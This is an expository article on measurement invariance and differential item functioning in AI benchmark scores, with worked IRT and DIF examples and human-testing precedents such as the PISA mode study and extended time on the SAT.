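# Measurement Invariance of AI Benchmark Scores Across Prompts, Scaffolds and Compute Budgets

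## What does it mean for a benchmark score to be invariant?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, and readers take that share as evidence of something they cannot observe directly, such as skill at mathematics or knowledge of medicine. Psychologists call this a construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions.

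*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that anyone who infers capability from a score has already assumed some theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test. Most such theories include an unstated assumption that it does not matter how the evaluator ran the model. Measurement invariance is the precise form of that assumption. Psychologists developed it to decide whether a test works the same way for different groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of two languages. With AI models, the comparison is often between two ways of running the same model.

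### Five choices behind a score

An elicitation condition is the full set of choices about how an evaluator runs a model on a benchmark. Five choices make it up.

- The prompt is the text in which the evaluator presents the item, including instructions and any worked examples. BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, has a "complete" version, in which the model continues a piece of code, and an "instruct" version, which describes the same task in ordinary language; according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, the same model scores differently on the two.
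- The scoring method is the way the evaluator reads an answer. On a multiple-choice question, one evaluator may look for a letter in the text that the model writes, while another compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest.
- Reasoning is the choice of whether the model works through intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. TUMLU, a set of exam questions in nine Turkic languages, has results both with and without step-by-step reasoning.
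- The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. One agent benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ships with four of them, under the names tool-calling, few-shot, act and react.
- The token budget is the most text, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words), that the model may process or produce on one attempt at an item. A limit of 2,000 tokens can cut off a proof that the same model would finish within 20,000.

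Two elicitation conditions present the same items and differ only in how the model receives and answers them. The network's guidance has a broader term, the evaluation protocol, which also includes the choice of items.

### The definition

Write X for the response to an item, θ (theta) for the model's ability, meaning its level on the construct, and C for the condition. The item is measurement invariant with respect to the condition when

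P(X = x | θ, C = c) = P(X = x | θ)

for every response x, every ability θ and every condition c. Someone who already knows how able a model is cannot predict its answer any better by also learning the condition.

Frederic Lord proposed the idea in 1980 as a requirement that an item have the same success curve in every group, and William Meredith later extended it to the whole distribution of responses. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, state it in the form above, but with group membership in place of the condition. A condition can be used there because the definition is neutral about the nature of the second variable, as Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) stress in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*. That variable may be sex or ethnic background, but also mood or work pressure, which change within one person from day to day.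 Prompts and scaffolds likewise vary while the trained model stays the same. *Measurement invariance across chronic conditions*, a study of a health questionnaire, explicitly lists the assessment context among the things that should not systematically influence the result.

When the equation fails for an item, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF): test takers of equal ability in different groups or conditions have different chances of giving a given answer. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with a questionnaire about height, a trait that can also be measured directly. One item asks whether the respondent would do well on a basketball team. A woman of 5.8 feet agrees because she compares herself with other women, while a man of the same height disagrees because he compares himself with other men. The item therefore has DIF with respect to sex.

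### Why average scores do not settle the matter

Average scores can differ between two conditions even when a benchmark is invariant, because ability itself may differ. *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Methods for Factorial Invariance with Latent Distribution Heterogeneity* gives the example of mathematics students outscoring psychology students on a mathematics test. The gap alone is not evidence that the test is unfair. Psychometricians, who study the theory of tests, call such a difference "impact". Under invariance, as Adolf and colleagues explain, a variable can affect the responses only through ability. So if writing out its reasoning makes a model better at the kind of mathematics the benchmark is meant to measure, its score should rise, and the items can still be invariant.

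Two groups can also have equal average scores on a test that is not invariant. *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006) discusses five analyses of the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning, in English- and Spanish-speaking patients. All five found differential item functioning (DIF) in the same four of its 21 items. Naming the season, the state and the city was easier for English speakers than for Spanish speakers of the same cognitive level. Repeating a phrase was easier for Spanish speakers, probably because the Spanish version of "no ifs, ands, or buts" is easier to say. Over the whole test these biases nearly cancelled, so two equally able groups would have had nearly the same average despite the four faulty items. Borsboom adds that deleting those items might have made the total score worse by upsetting the balance.

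Strict invariance is all or nothing, whereas differential item functioning comes in degrees. Exact equality almost never holds, so with enough data a statistical test will flag nearly every item. In practice, the importance of a departure from invariance depends on how large it is relative to the difference the evaluator hopes to detect. A bias of one percentage point could reverse the ranking of two models that are half a point apart, but not of two that are thirty points apart.

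### Models, items and two equations

An analyst needs the individual answers because averages hide too much. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the data from any evaluation as a response matrix, a table with one row per system, one column per item, and the result in each cell. Its table for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, has 48 models and 12,257 questions. Its table for SWE-bench Verified, where systems fix faults in real software, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row in that table is a model combined with a scaffold, so any ability the analyst estimates from it belongs partly to the scaffold. To study two conditions, the analyst needs two such tables with the same rows and columns.

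Item response theory (IRT) explains each cell by a property of the row and one or more properties of the column. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, sets out for AI systems:

log-odds of success = θᵢ − βⱼ

Here θᵢ is the ability of model i and βⱼ is the difficulty of item j. The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a 50 per cent chance of success, 1 to 73 per cent, 2 to 88 per cent and −1 to 27 per cent, so a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Subtracting one model's log-odds from another's on the same item cancels βⱼ, so the difference between two models is the same on every item. The Rasch model also justifies the usual practice of counting correct answers, because if the equation holds, once we know how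 many items a model got right, knowing which ones tells us nothing more about its ability.

The two-parameter logistic model gives each item a discrimination aⱼ as well:

log-odds of success = aⱼ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

An item's discrimination is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around the item's difficulty. If two items both have difficulty 0, but one is steep (discrimination 2) and the other flat (discrimination 0.5), a model of ability 1 has an 88 per cent chance on the steep item and 62 per cent on the flat one. A model of ability −1 has a 12 per cent chance on the steep item and 38 per cent on the flat one. The steep item is easier than the flat one for strong models but harder for weak ones, so the order of items from easy to hard may depend on which model is answering. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the items with flat curves are ones that even some strong language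 models failed.

Both equations assume that models can be ranked in a single order. As *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. If one model beats another at mathematics but loses to it at coding, that pattern fails even when the prompt and budget stay the same. This is a reason to split the benchmark or use a richer equation, but it is a separate problem from a change between conditions. Despite this limitation, statistical models of this family are already in official use. NIST, the US standards institute, applied generalized linear mixed models, a class of regressions that includes versions of the Rasch model, to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and obtained estimates of item difficulty alongside the accuracy figures.

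### A small example

Take three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, with abilities 2, 1 and 0, and four items with difficulties −1, 0, 1 and 2. In the first condition the models answer directly, and the Rasch model holds. It gives these chances of success, in per cent:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 76.6 |
| Birch | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 59.5 |
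| Cedar | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 | 40.5 |

Now the evaluator changes the condition, perhaps by letting the models reason first. For studies of people who work with and without AI assistance, Stanford AIMS Lab extends the Rasch model by one term, and the same algebra serves for AI models in two conditions:

log-odds of success = θᵢ − βⱼ + τ꜀

The term τ꜀ (tau) is the effect of condition c, and it is the same for every model and every item. Adding a term for each pairing of model and condition allows a condition to help some models more than others, which is a model-by-condition interaction. Adding a term for each pairing of item and condition allows a condition to make some items easier relative to the rest, which is an item-by-condition interaction, or DIF across conditions. The next table includes one kind of effect at a time.

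| | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Items from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 76.6 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second condition, equal gain | 88.7 | 76.6 | 59.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second condition, two models reversed | 76.6 | 88.7 | 40.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Second condition, two items reversed | 76.6 | 59.5 | 40.5 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |

In the equal-gain row, every model's log-odds rise by 1 on every item. Neither order changes, so a leaderboard that runs all its models in one condition is unaffected. Comparisons across conditions can mislead, however. Birch's average in the second condition is exactly Ash's average in the first, so someone who took the two numbers from separate published reports would wrongly call the models equal. Similarly, if a company's safety policy required extra precautions above 75 per cent, Birch would need them in one condition but not the other.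 The gain is 12.1 percentage points for Ash and 19.0 for Cedar, because Ash had less room to improve, and an analyst who looked only at percentage points might conclude that the new condition favours weak models. Ndzomga, in a 2026 study that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites, found something close to this pattern in real data. Across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, changes of scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, while the order of the models remained stable.

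In the row where two models change places, Birch gains 2 on the log-odds scale and the others gain nothing. This is a problem for choosing the best model, which is what people most often use benchmarks for. Running every model in the same condition does not remove the problem, because another equally reasonable condition would have produced a different winner. Jo and Wilson found opposite effects when they reworded benchmark questions for seven open models. On a task about rhyming words, a small Llama model scored lower with the original wording than with the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. In the worst cases among their tasks, the original wording moved a score by 15 percentage points. Shifts of that size in both directions are enough to reorder a leaderboard where the scores are close.

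In the last row, items 2 and 3 have swapped difficulties, and every average is unchanged. The swap still matters to anyone who uses single items or a subset of them. If an evaluator runs only items 1 and 2 to save money, Birch's average is 80.6 per cent in the first condition and 69.0 in the second, though its ability is the same in both. Difficulty estimates from one condition would also mislead in the other, as would any claim about which kinds of problem are still hard for models.

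Whether models stay in the same order after such a change depends on its cause. If an item has only become harder for everyone, as a clumsy translation might make it, Borsboom sees no need to discard it when ranking test takers within one group. But an item can also begin to draw on a second ability that test takers have in unequal amounts. He suspects this of the question "What state are we in?", which probably depends on education as well as cognitive functioning, and so distorts comparisons among Spanish speakers as well as between them and English speakers. A benchmark that accepts answers only in a rigid format could similarly distort comparisons by rewarding skill at following formats. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, provides some evidence that format affects rankings. On a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the ranking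 of models resembled the rankings on other multiple-choice tests more than those on free-response refusal tests. Those tests also differ in their items, so the comparison is suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of format.

Whether a change in the example breaks invariance depends on how ability, θ, is defined. If θ belongs to the model alone and stays the same whatever the evaluator does, then all of the changes break invariance, because knowing the condition helps to predict the answers even when θ is known. If θ belongs to the model in a given condition, then Ash, Birch and Cedar all become more able in the equal-gain row, Birch overtakes Ash in the next, and invariance holds in both rows. Under this second definition, only the exchange of difficulties between items 2 and 3 breaks invariance, because no change in the models' abilities can reproduce it.

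The responses alone are not enough to tell which of these readings is correct. In the Rasch model, adding 1 to every ability predicts the same table as subtracting 1 from every difficulty. Jo and Wilson prove a similar result for question wording. When a benchmark's phrasings are not independent of one another, adding any constant to a model's true performance and subtracting it from the effect of the phrasing leaves the predicted scores unchanged. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) encounters the same difficulty with translated benchmarks. Classical DIF analysis compares test takers of equal ability, but that matching is ill-defined when the same models take every version and the language itself affects their performance. An analyst therefore needs something from outside the table, such as a set of anchor items that the analyst assumes work alike in both conditions,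 or a prior decision about whether the score should describe the model or the model together with its scaffold.

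## How do psychometricians test for invariance?

Psychometricians look for failures of invariance in two ways. In factor analysis, they fit a model to all the items at once and check how much of it can be kept the same for two groups. In item-level tests, they examine one item at a time and compare people from each group who have about the same ability. By convention, one group is called the reference group and the other the focal group, which is usually the one that a faulty test might harm. The same calculations work for two conditions, such as a test on paper and the same test on a computer, but using them on AI models raises additional problems.

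### The four levels

In factor analysis, a test taker's score xⱼ on item j is a straight-line function of ability plus a remainder:

xⱼ = νⱼ + λⱼθ + εⱼ

The intercept νⱼ (nu) is the expected score of someone whose ability θ is zero. The loading λⱼ (lambda) is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds. The residual εⱼ (epsilon) is the part of the score that ability does not explain. The analyst first lets each group have its own values, then requires one kind of value after another to be equal in both groups, checking at each step whether the model still fits. Under one common rule, a step fails if the comparative fit index, a measure of fit that normally lies between 0 and 1, falls by more than 0.01.

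Configural invariance, the lowest level, requires only that the test have the same number of underlying traits in both groups, with the same items belonging to each trait. It establishes that the test has a similar structure in both groups, but does not justify comparing any numbers between them. A mathematics test would fail if all its items reflected a single skill among native speakers, but the word problems formed a separate cluster, driven by reading, among pupils still learning the language.

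Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so one more unit of ability raises scores by the same number of points in both groups. Researchers can then compare how ability relates to other variables, such as whether an extra year of school goes with the same rise in ability for boys and girls. They still cannot compare group averages, because an item could be easier for one group at every level of ability. When metric invariance fails, an item separates strong from weak test takers better in one group than in the other.

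Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and most researchers aim for this level. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, writes it as E(X | θ, G) = E(X | θ), where E is the expected score and G is the group. Equally able people then have the same expected score, so a gap between group averages reflects a gap in ability. The basketball question in the height questionnaire fails at this level.

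Strict invariance requires the residuals to have the same variance across groups as well. William Meredith, whose 1993 paper distinguished the weak (metric), strong (scalar) and strict forms, argued that comparisons between individuals need the strict one. Suppose two equally able applicants from different groups each have an expected score one point below the pass mark. If the residuals are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point in the first applicant's group and two points in the second's, the first applicant has a 16 per cent chance of passing and the second has a 31 per cent chance.

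Even strict invariance does not guarantee that two people with the same total score have the same expected ability. A score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's ability lies somewhere between the score and the average of that person's group. Sočan shows that when the test is equally reliable in both groups, people with the same score differ in expected ability by

κ(1 − ω)

Here κ (kappa) is the gap in average ability between the groups, and ω (omega) is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in total scores that ability explains. With a gap of half a standard deviation and an ω of 0.8, the difference is a tenth of a standard deviation. It shrinks as reliability rises and would disappear if the test were perfectly reliable. If reliability also differs between the groups, the difference grows towards the extremes of the scale. On a ten-item resilience questionnaire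 scored from 0 to 40, it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations only for people who scored 12 or lower.

Real tests seldom pass every step on every item. In 1989 Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén drew attention to a compromise called partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the values for the faulty items differ between groups and keeps the rest equal. The remaining items put both groups on the same scale, so the analyst can compare their average abilities. The comparison has to use the model's ability estimates, because a simple count of correct answers still includes the bias of the faulty items.

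### Testing a single item

For items scored right or wrong, a threshold replaces the intercept, and the model is very close to the two-parameter logistic model. The loading then corresponds to the item's discrimination and the threshold to its difficulty. Much of the work on such items, however, uses methods that detect differential item functioning (DIF) without fitting a model to the whole test.

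The Mantel-Haenszel test is the classic one. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, trace it to a biostatistical method of 1959 that Holland and Thayer brought into testing in the 1980s. The analyst sorts people into strata by total score, so that each stratum contains people of similar ability, and counts right and wrong answers to the item in each group. Call the reference group's right and wrong answers in stratum k Aₖ and Bₖ, the focal group's Cₖ and Dₖ, and the number of people in the stratum Nₖ. The common odds ratio is

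α = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) ÷ Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

A value of 1 means that the odds of a right answer are the same for both groups once ability is equal. A value above 1 means that the item favours the reference group. Here is an invented item with two strata:

| Stratum | Reference right (A) | Reference wrong (B) | Focal right (C) | Focal wrong (D) | AD / N | BC / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total scores | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 | 16 | 6 |
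| High total scores | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 16 | 6 |

The sums are 32 and 12, so α is 2.67: at equal ability, the reference group's odds of a right answer are more than two and a half times the focal group's. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company that developed much of this work, puts the result on a scale centred on zero:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

For this item Δ (delta) is about −2.3, and the minus sign shows that the focal group is at a disadvantage. The analyst must also rule out chance. The test statistic compares Aₖ with Eₖ, the number of right answers the reference group would have if group made no difference, and divides by the variance Vₖ of that number:

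χ² = (|Σ(Aₖ − Eₖ)| − 0.5)² ÷ ΣVₖ

In each stratum, the reference group has 10 more right answers than expected and the variance is 10.55, so χ² is 18.0, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. ETS counts DIF as large when the absolute value of Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. This item meets both conditions, with an absolute value about 2.4 standard errors above 1.

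The Mantel-Haenszel test works well for uniform DIF, where an item favours the same group at every level of ability. It can miss non-uniform DIF, where the advantage depends on ability. Suppose the low stratum stays as it is, but the two groups swap results in the high stratum, giving the focal group 80 right answers and the reference group 60. The sums become 22 and 22, so α is 1 and the test detects no DIF, although the item favours a different group in each stratum.

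Logistic regression can detect both kinds. The analyst predicts the answer from ability (usually the total score), group membership G, coded 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, and the product of the two:

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁θ + b₂G + b₃θG

An item has uniform DIF if b₂ is nonzero and b₃ is zero, and non-uniform DIF if b₃ is nonzero. The analyst fits the equation with and without the terms being tested and compares the fits. For the item in the table, b₂ is −0.98 and b₃ is zero, and multiplying b₂ by 2.35 gives the same Δ of −2.3. With the low stratum coded as 0 and the high stratum as 1, the item with the swap has a b₂ of −0.98 and a b₃ of 1.96, so the focal group's disadvantage among weak test takers becomes an equal advantage among strong ones.

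Both methods treat the total score as if it were ability. The likelihood-ratio test from item response theory (IRT) estimates ability and the properties of the items together instead. It extends the two-parameter model so that the item may have a different discrimination and difficulty in the focal group:

log-odds of success = (aⱼ + a′ⱼG)(θ − βⱼ − β′ⱼG)

The analyst fits this model once with a′ⱼ and β′ⱼ fixed at zero and once with both free. If L₀ and L₁ are the likelihoods of the data under the two versions, the test statistic is

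G² = 2(ln L₁ − ln L₀)

The second version has two more free parameters, so a value above 5.99 is significant at the 5 per cent level. DIF is uniform if only β′ⱼ is non-zero, and non-uniform if a′ⱼ is non-zero. This approach uses the data more fully but needs a larger sample and a model that fits.

### How large is large?

Because significance depends so much on the number of test takers, analysts also grade the size of DIF. On the ETS scale, a Δ below 1 in either direction is negligible (category A), from 1 to 1.5 is moderate (B), and 1.5 or more is large (C). At an ability level where half of the reference group answers correctly, 39.5 per cent of the focal group does so if Δ is −1, and 34.6 per cent if Δ is −1.5. For the invented item, with a Δ of −2.3, the figure is 27 per cent.

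Other methods measure the size of DIF differently, and researchers disagree about the cutoffs. For logistic regression, many use the gain in R², which is how much better the equation fits once it includes the group. In 1997 Zumbo and Thomas called a gain below 0.13 negligible. In 2001 Jodoin and Gierl lowered that limit to 0.035 and set the boundary for large DIF at 0.07. Cichrová and colleagues now propose 0.010 and 0.021 for uniform DIF. A gain of 0.10 would be negligible by the 1997 limit but is almost five times their boundary for large DIF.

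Cichrová and colleagues base the proposal on 1,008 simulated settings, each of which they ran 1,000 times with a known amount of DIF. The 2001 limits classified 27 per cent of the items with uniform DIF correctly, and the new limits classified 63 per cent correctly. The main improvement was for large DIF, where the share of correct classifications rose from 18 to 87 per cent. For negligible DIF it fell from 51 to 38 per cent, so the new limits produce more false alarms. The correct categories come from a scale that the researchers tied to the ETS values of 1 and 1.5. The simulation therefore shows how to bring the other measures into line with ETS, but not that 1.5 is the right threshold for large DIF.

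The choice of measure and cut-off can change how an item's DIF is rated. In a survey of 180,553 adolescents, 15-year-olds reported trouble sleeping more often than 11-year-olds with the same overall level of complaints (nearly 83 and 70 per cent at one such level). Under the old limits, this item's DIF was negligible by R², moderate by a measure based on differences in percentages, and large by Δ. The new limits raised the R² rating to moderate but lowered the rating on one version of the percentage measure to negligible, so the ratings still ranged from negligible to large. *Investigating item parameter drift* reports that when researchers compared paper and computer versions of 81 mathematics items, one criterion flagged three items and the R² criterion flagged none. A claim that a test has no serious DIF is hard to interpret unless the analyst names the measure and the cut-off.

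### Choosing the items to trust

All these methods compare people of equal ability, but they usually estimate ability from the very test being examined, so faulty items distort the matching. Suppose five of 20 items are harder for the focal group by 1 on the log-odds scale, and an analyst sets the scale so that average difficulty is equal in both groups. The focal group's ability is then underestimated by 0.25. The 15 sound items appear 0.25 easier for that group, and the five faulty ones appear only 0.75 harder. Cichrová and colleagues found this contamination in simulations. With samples of 10,000 and very strong DIF in a few items, the methods flagged 44 per cent of the sound items, though the DIF in all of these was classed as negligible.

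The usual remedy is purification, in which the analyst tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the total score, matches people again on the new total, and repeats until the set of flagged items stops changing. The remaining items serve as anchors. In the IRT test, the analyst can also choose anchors beforehand, either by judging which items look identical in both versions or by picking those with the least DIF in a first pass. A larger set of anchors links the groups more precisely but is more likely to include an item with DIF.

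Purification works only when most items are sound, or when their faults roughly cancel. If 15 of the 20 items were harder by 1 for the focal group, the five sound items would appear 0.75 easier for that group and the faulty ones only 0.25 harder. An analyst would probably throw out the sound items and keep the faulty ones. If all 20 were harder by the same amount, no item would stand out, and the focal group would look less able.

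When psychometricians compare test conditions rather than groups of people, they can assign test takers to conditions at random. The two groups then have the same distribution of ability apart from sampling error, so the analyst does not have to assume that any particular item works the same way in both conditions. The analyst can detect even a shift that affects every item equally, although its interpretation still depends on what the score is meant to describe.

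### From DIF to bias

To call a flagged item biased, an analyst must show that the cause of the DIF lies outside the construct. Cichrová and colleagues say that an item should be removed if it draws on a second trait that the test shouldn't measure, but that it may be reasonable to keep the item if that trait is part of what the test should measure. One of their examples is a question about childhood diseases from a Czech entrance test for medical school, which showed DIF between men and women among 1,407 applicants. Knowledge of childhood diseases is relevant to medicine, so the DIF might reflect a real difference in relevant knowledge, and deleting the item could make the test less valid.

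Statistics on right and wrong answers cannot settle such a case, so analysts look at the wording, ask experts, or study how people reached their answers. In *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) use time-stamped records of what adults did in tasks such as sorting e-mails into folders. Two people can give the same wrong answer, one after a systematic but mistaken search and the other after hardly trying. Using American data from an international survey of adult skills, they found that adding such records to a DIF analysis can help identify and reduce group differences that come from something other than the skill being tested.

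### Paper against computer

The closest human precedent for a change of elicitation condition is the move of large tests from paper to computer. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), switched in 2015. In the trial beforehand, schools in dozens of countries randomly assigned students to answer the same questions from earlier rounds on paper or on computer. *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* (OECD, 2016) compares three explanations of what the computer changed. In the first, every item became harder or easier by the same amount. In the second, each item could shift by its own amount, which is DIF across conditions. The third added a second ability, specific to working on a computer, so that the change could help some students and hurt others.

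The equal shift fitted the data worst. In science, letting each item have its own shift lowered the Akaike information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, by about 16,700, and adding the second ability lowered it by a further 4,750. In mathematics, the reductions were about 7,000 and 700. The third explanation fitted best in every subject, but OECD chose the second because the students' estimated scores under the two correlated at 0.999 and the extra ability made almost no practical difference. Most of the shifts made items harder on the computer, some made them easier, and many were too small to distinguish from zero. OECD relied on partial invariance by using the unaffected items to link the new test to the old one.

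The correlation of 0.94 between item difficulties on paper and on computer is weaker evidence than it looks for OECD's conclusion that the two versions measure the same construct. A correlation ignores any shift that all items share, and it can stay high while a few items change a great deal. The comparison of the three models is better evidence.

The order of countries hardly changed. After the adjustment for single items, the average science scores of the paper and computer groups agreed across countries at least as well as those of two random halves of the schools (R² of 0.96 against 0.87). However, the national samples were small, so the trial could have missed moderate effects in particular countries. John Jerrim and colleagues found lower scores on the computer in the trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. *Caution Needed in Interpreting PISA 2015 Results*, by the advocacy group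 Save Our Schools, reports average gaps of 22, 15 and 11 points. These gaps are consistent with OECD's figures, which describe what remained after the adjustment, and they show how far a country's trend could have moved without one. Because some countries still use paper, the 2015 trial remains central to OECD's case that paper and computer results are comparable.

*Assessment mode effects and their relationship with item characteristics* found a milder version of the same result in school examinations from Cambridge University Press & Assessment. A few items had DIF between screen and paper, but within each subject neither version was consistently harder. In both cases the main change was in which items were hard, and there was little sign that the order of the test takers changed.

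### Extra time

In *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance*, Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005) gave students sections of the SAT, an American college admissions test, with the standard time, one and a half times the standard, or double. Extra time raised the scores of students of medium and high ability but did little or nothing for those of low ability. The effect was larger in mathematics than in the verbal sections, and too much time may even have lowered scores. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley had earlier estimated that time pressure lowered scores by about 20 points in mathematics and fewer than 10 in the verbal part, and they also found that the weakest students gained nothing when that pressure was eased. Mandinach and colleagues suggest that more time does not help students who don't know how to solve the problem.

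According to Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, Howard Wainer and colleagues also found that more able students gained more from extra time on the mathematics half of the test. Bridgeman and Trapani worked on that study too, so it is not fully independent support. A ceiling on scores cannot explain the pattern, because the strongest students had the least room to improve. This is an interaction between person and condition, analogous to a model-by-condition interaction. Here it widened existing gaps, which need not change the ranking if everyone has the same time. It would matter a good deal when comparing a student who had standard time with one who had extra time.

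Under a commonly used ETS guideline, a test is unspeeded if virtually everyone answers at least three quarters of the items and 80 per cent of test takers reach the last one. The SAT met that standard, but the guideline does not account for people who finish by rushing. A time limit can therefore affect scores even when few test takers run out of time. A similar question is whether a token budget can affect a model's scores even when few responses reach the limit.

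*The Role of Extended Time on the SAT Reasoning Test* (Lindstrom, 2006) examined whether extra time changed what the SAT measured or only how well students did on it. The study tested the levels of invariance using data from 4,952 students who took a revised version of the test in March 2005. Loadings, thresholds and factor variances were equal between students without disabilities who had standard time and students with disabilities who had extra time. This result is compatible with the uneven gains in the experiments, because invariance can still hold if extra time makes some students better at the whole test.

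Lindstrom's comparison also lacked random assignment, so the two groups differed in disability as well as in time. An effect of extra time on particular items could therefore have cancelled an effect of disability. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to give students with and without disabilities both time limits, as Mandinach and colleagues did, and then test the items for invariance.

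## Can these tests be used when the test takers are AI models?

Most of these tests work with AI models if the analyst changes the design and drops some assumptions about sampling. In the PISA trial, different students took the paper and computer versions because students may remember questions they have already answered. A language model normally starts each run with no memory of the last, so an evaluator can give the same model the same items in every condition. However, there are far fewer models than students, many models are closely related, and some developers may have trained their models on the test items.

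### What changes with models

When one model takes both versions, the evaluator can compare its results item by item, which removes much of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the benefit for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the evaluator compares only overall scores, a gap must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same statistics apply to one model tested in two conditions, and the gain may be larger because its two sets of answers are likely to be more alike than those of two different models.

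The shortage of models matters most when the analyst tests single items. Lindstrom's study of extra time had nearly 5,000 students, but Stanford AIMS Lab's table for MMLU-Pro has only 48 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which standard IRT estimation was built. As a rough calculation, suppose 48 models each have an even chance on an item and answer it once in each condition, and all the answers are independent. A shift in the item's difficulty must then reach about 0.8 on the log-odds scale to be significant, though ETS would already call a shift of 0.64 large. With ten answers per model in each condition, the threshold falls to about 0.25.

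Collecting more answers from the same models does not make those models a representative sample. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) ask what the population of language models is. About 4,500 models appear on one public leaderboard, but many derive from a handful of pre-trained models. Ten variants of one model are closer to one test taker than to ten, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident. A common remedy is to resample whole families of models when calculating confidence intervals, which usually makes the intervals wider.

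IRT also assumes that a test taker has some chance of success on each item. Evaluators often set a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, to zero so that it always picks the most likely one. In principle, the model then gives the same answer every time, and its chance of success on an item is either 0 or 1. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that this setting hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. A model that rates the right answer only slightly more likely than the alternatives looks the same as one that gives it nearly all the probability. In practice, answers can still vary between runs. Yuan and colleagues, cited by Messing, found that differences in computing infrastructure alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature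 zero. Repeated runs are more informative at the temperature people normally use.

Training on the test items can itself cause differential item functioning (DIF). A model that has memorised an item's published wording may fail a rewording that is no harder to understand. The item then seems harder in the new condition, but only for models trained on it, and researchers can seldom identify those models from public records.

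### A model with five terms

One equation can hold all the effects that an analyst needs to separate:

log-odds of success = θᵢ + τ꜀ + γᵢ꜀ − βⱼ − δⱼ꜀

Here θᵢ, βⱼ and τ꜀ are, as before, the model's ability, the item's difficulty and the condition's shared shift. The model-by-condition term γᵢ꜀ (gamma) is the extra help model i gets from the condition, and the item-by-condition term δⱼ꜀ (delta) is the extra difficulty the condition adds to item j. This δ is unrelated to the ETS measure Δ.

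The advantage of a paired design shows when we subtract the equation for condition c from the equation for condition d:

change in log-odds = (τ_d − τ_c) + (γᵢ_d − γᵢ_c) − (δⱼ_d − δⱼ_c)

The baseline ability and the baseline difficulty no longer appear, so the analyst doesn't have to find test takers of equal ability in two groups, a step most DIF methods depend on.

One ambiguity remains, however. Add any constant k to τ꜀ and to every δⱼ꜀ in the same condition, and the predictions stay exactly as they were, because

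(τ꜀ + k) − (δⱼ꜀ + k) = τ꜀ − δⱼ꜀

Suppose that in a new condition every model's log-odds rise by 1 on items 1, 2 and 3 and do not change on item 4. Setting all the terms of the old condition to zero, at least three accounts fit these results perfectly:

| Account | τ | δ, items 1 to 3 | δ, item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models became abler, and item 4 became harder | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average difficulty did not change | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
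| Ability did not change, and items 1 to 3 became easier | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In all three, item 4 became harder by 1 relative to the others. They differ in whether the models improved, and more runs on these four items would not settle it. The Rasch model cannot distinguish a uniform gain in ability from a uniform fall in difficulty, even with a paired design. The same ambiguity exists between τ꜀ and the model terms, so the data show which models gained more than others but not how to divide the common gain between τ꜀ and those terms.

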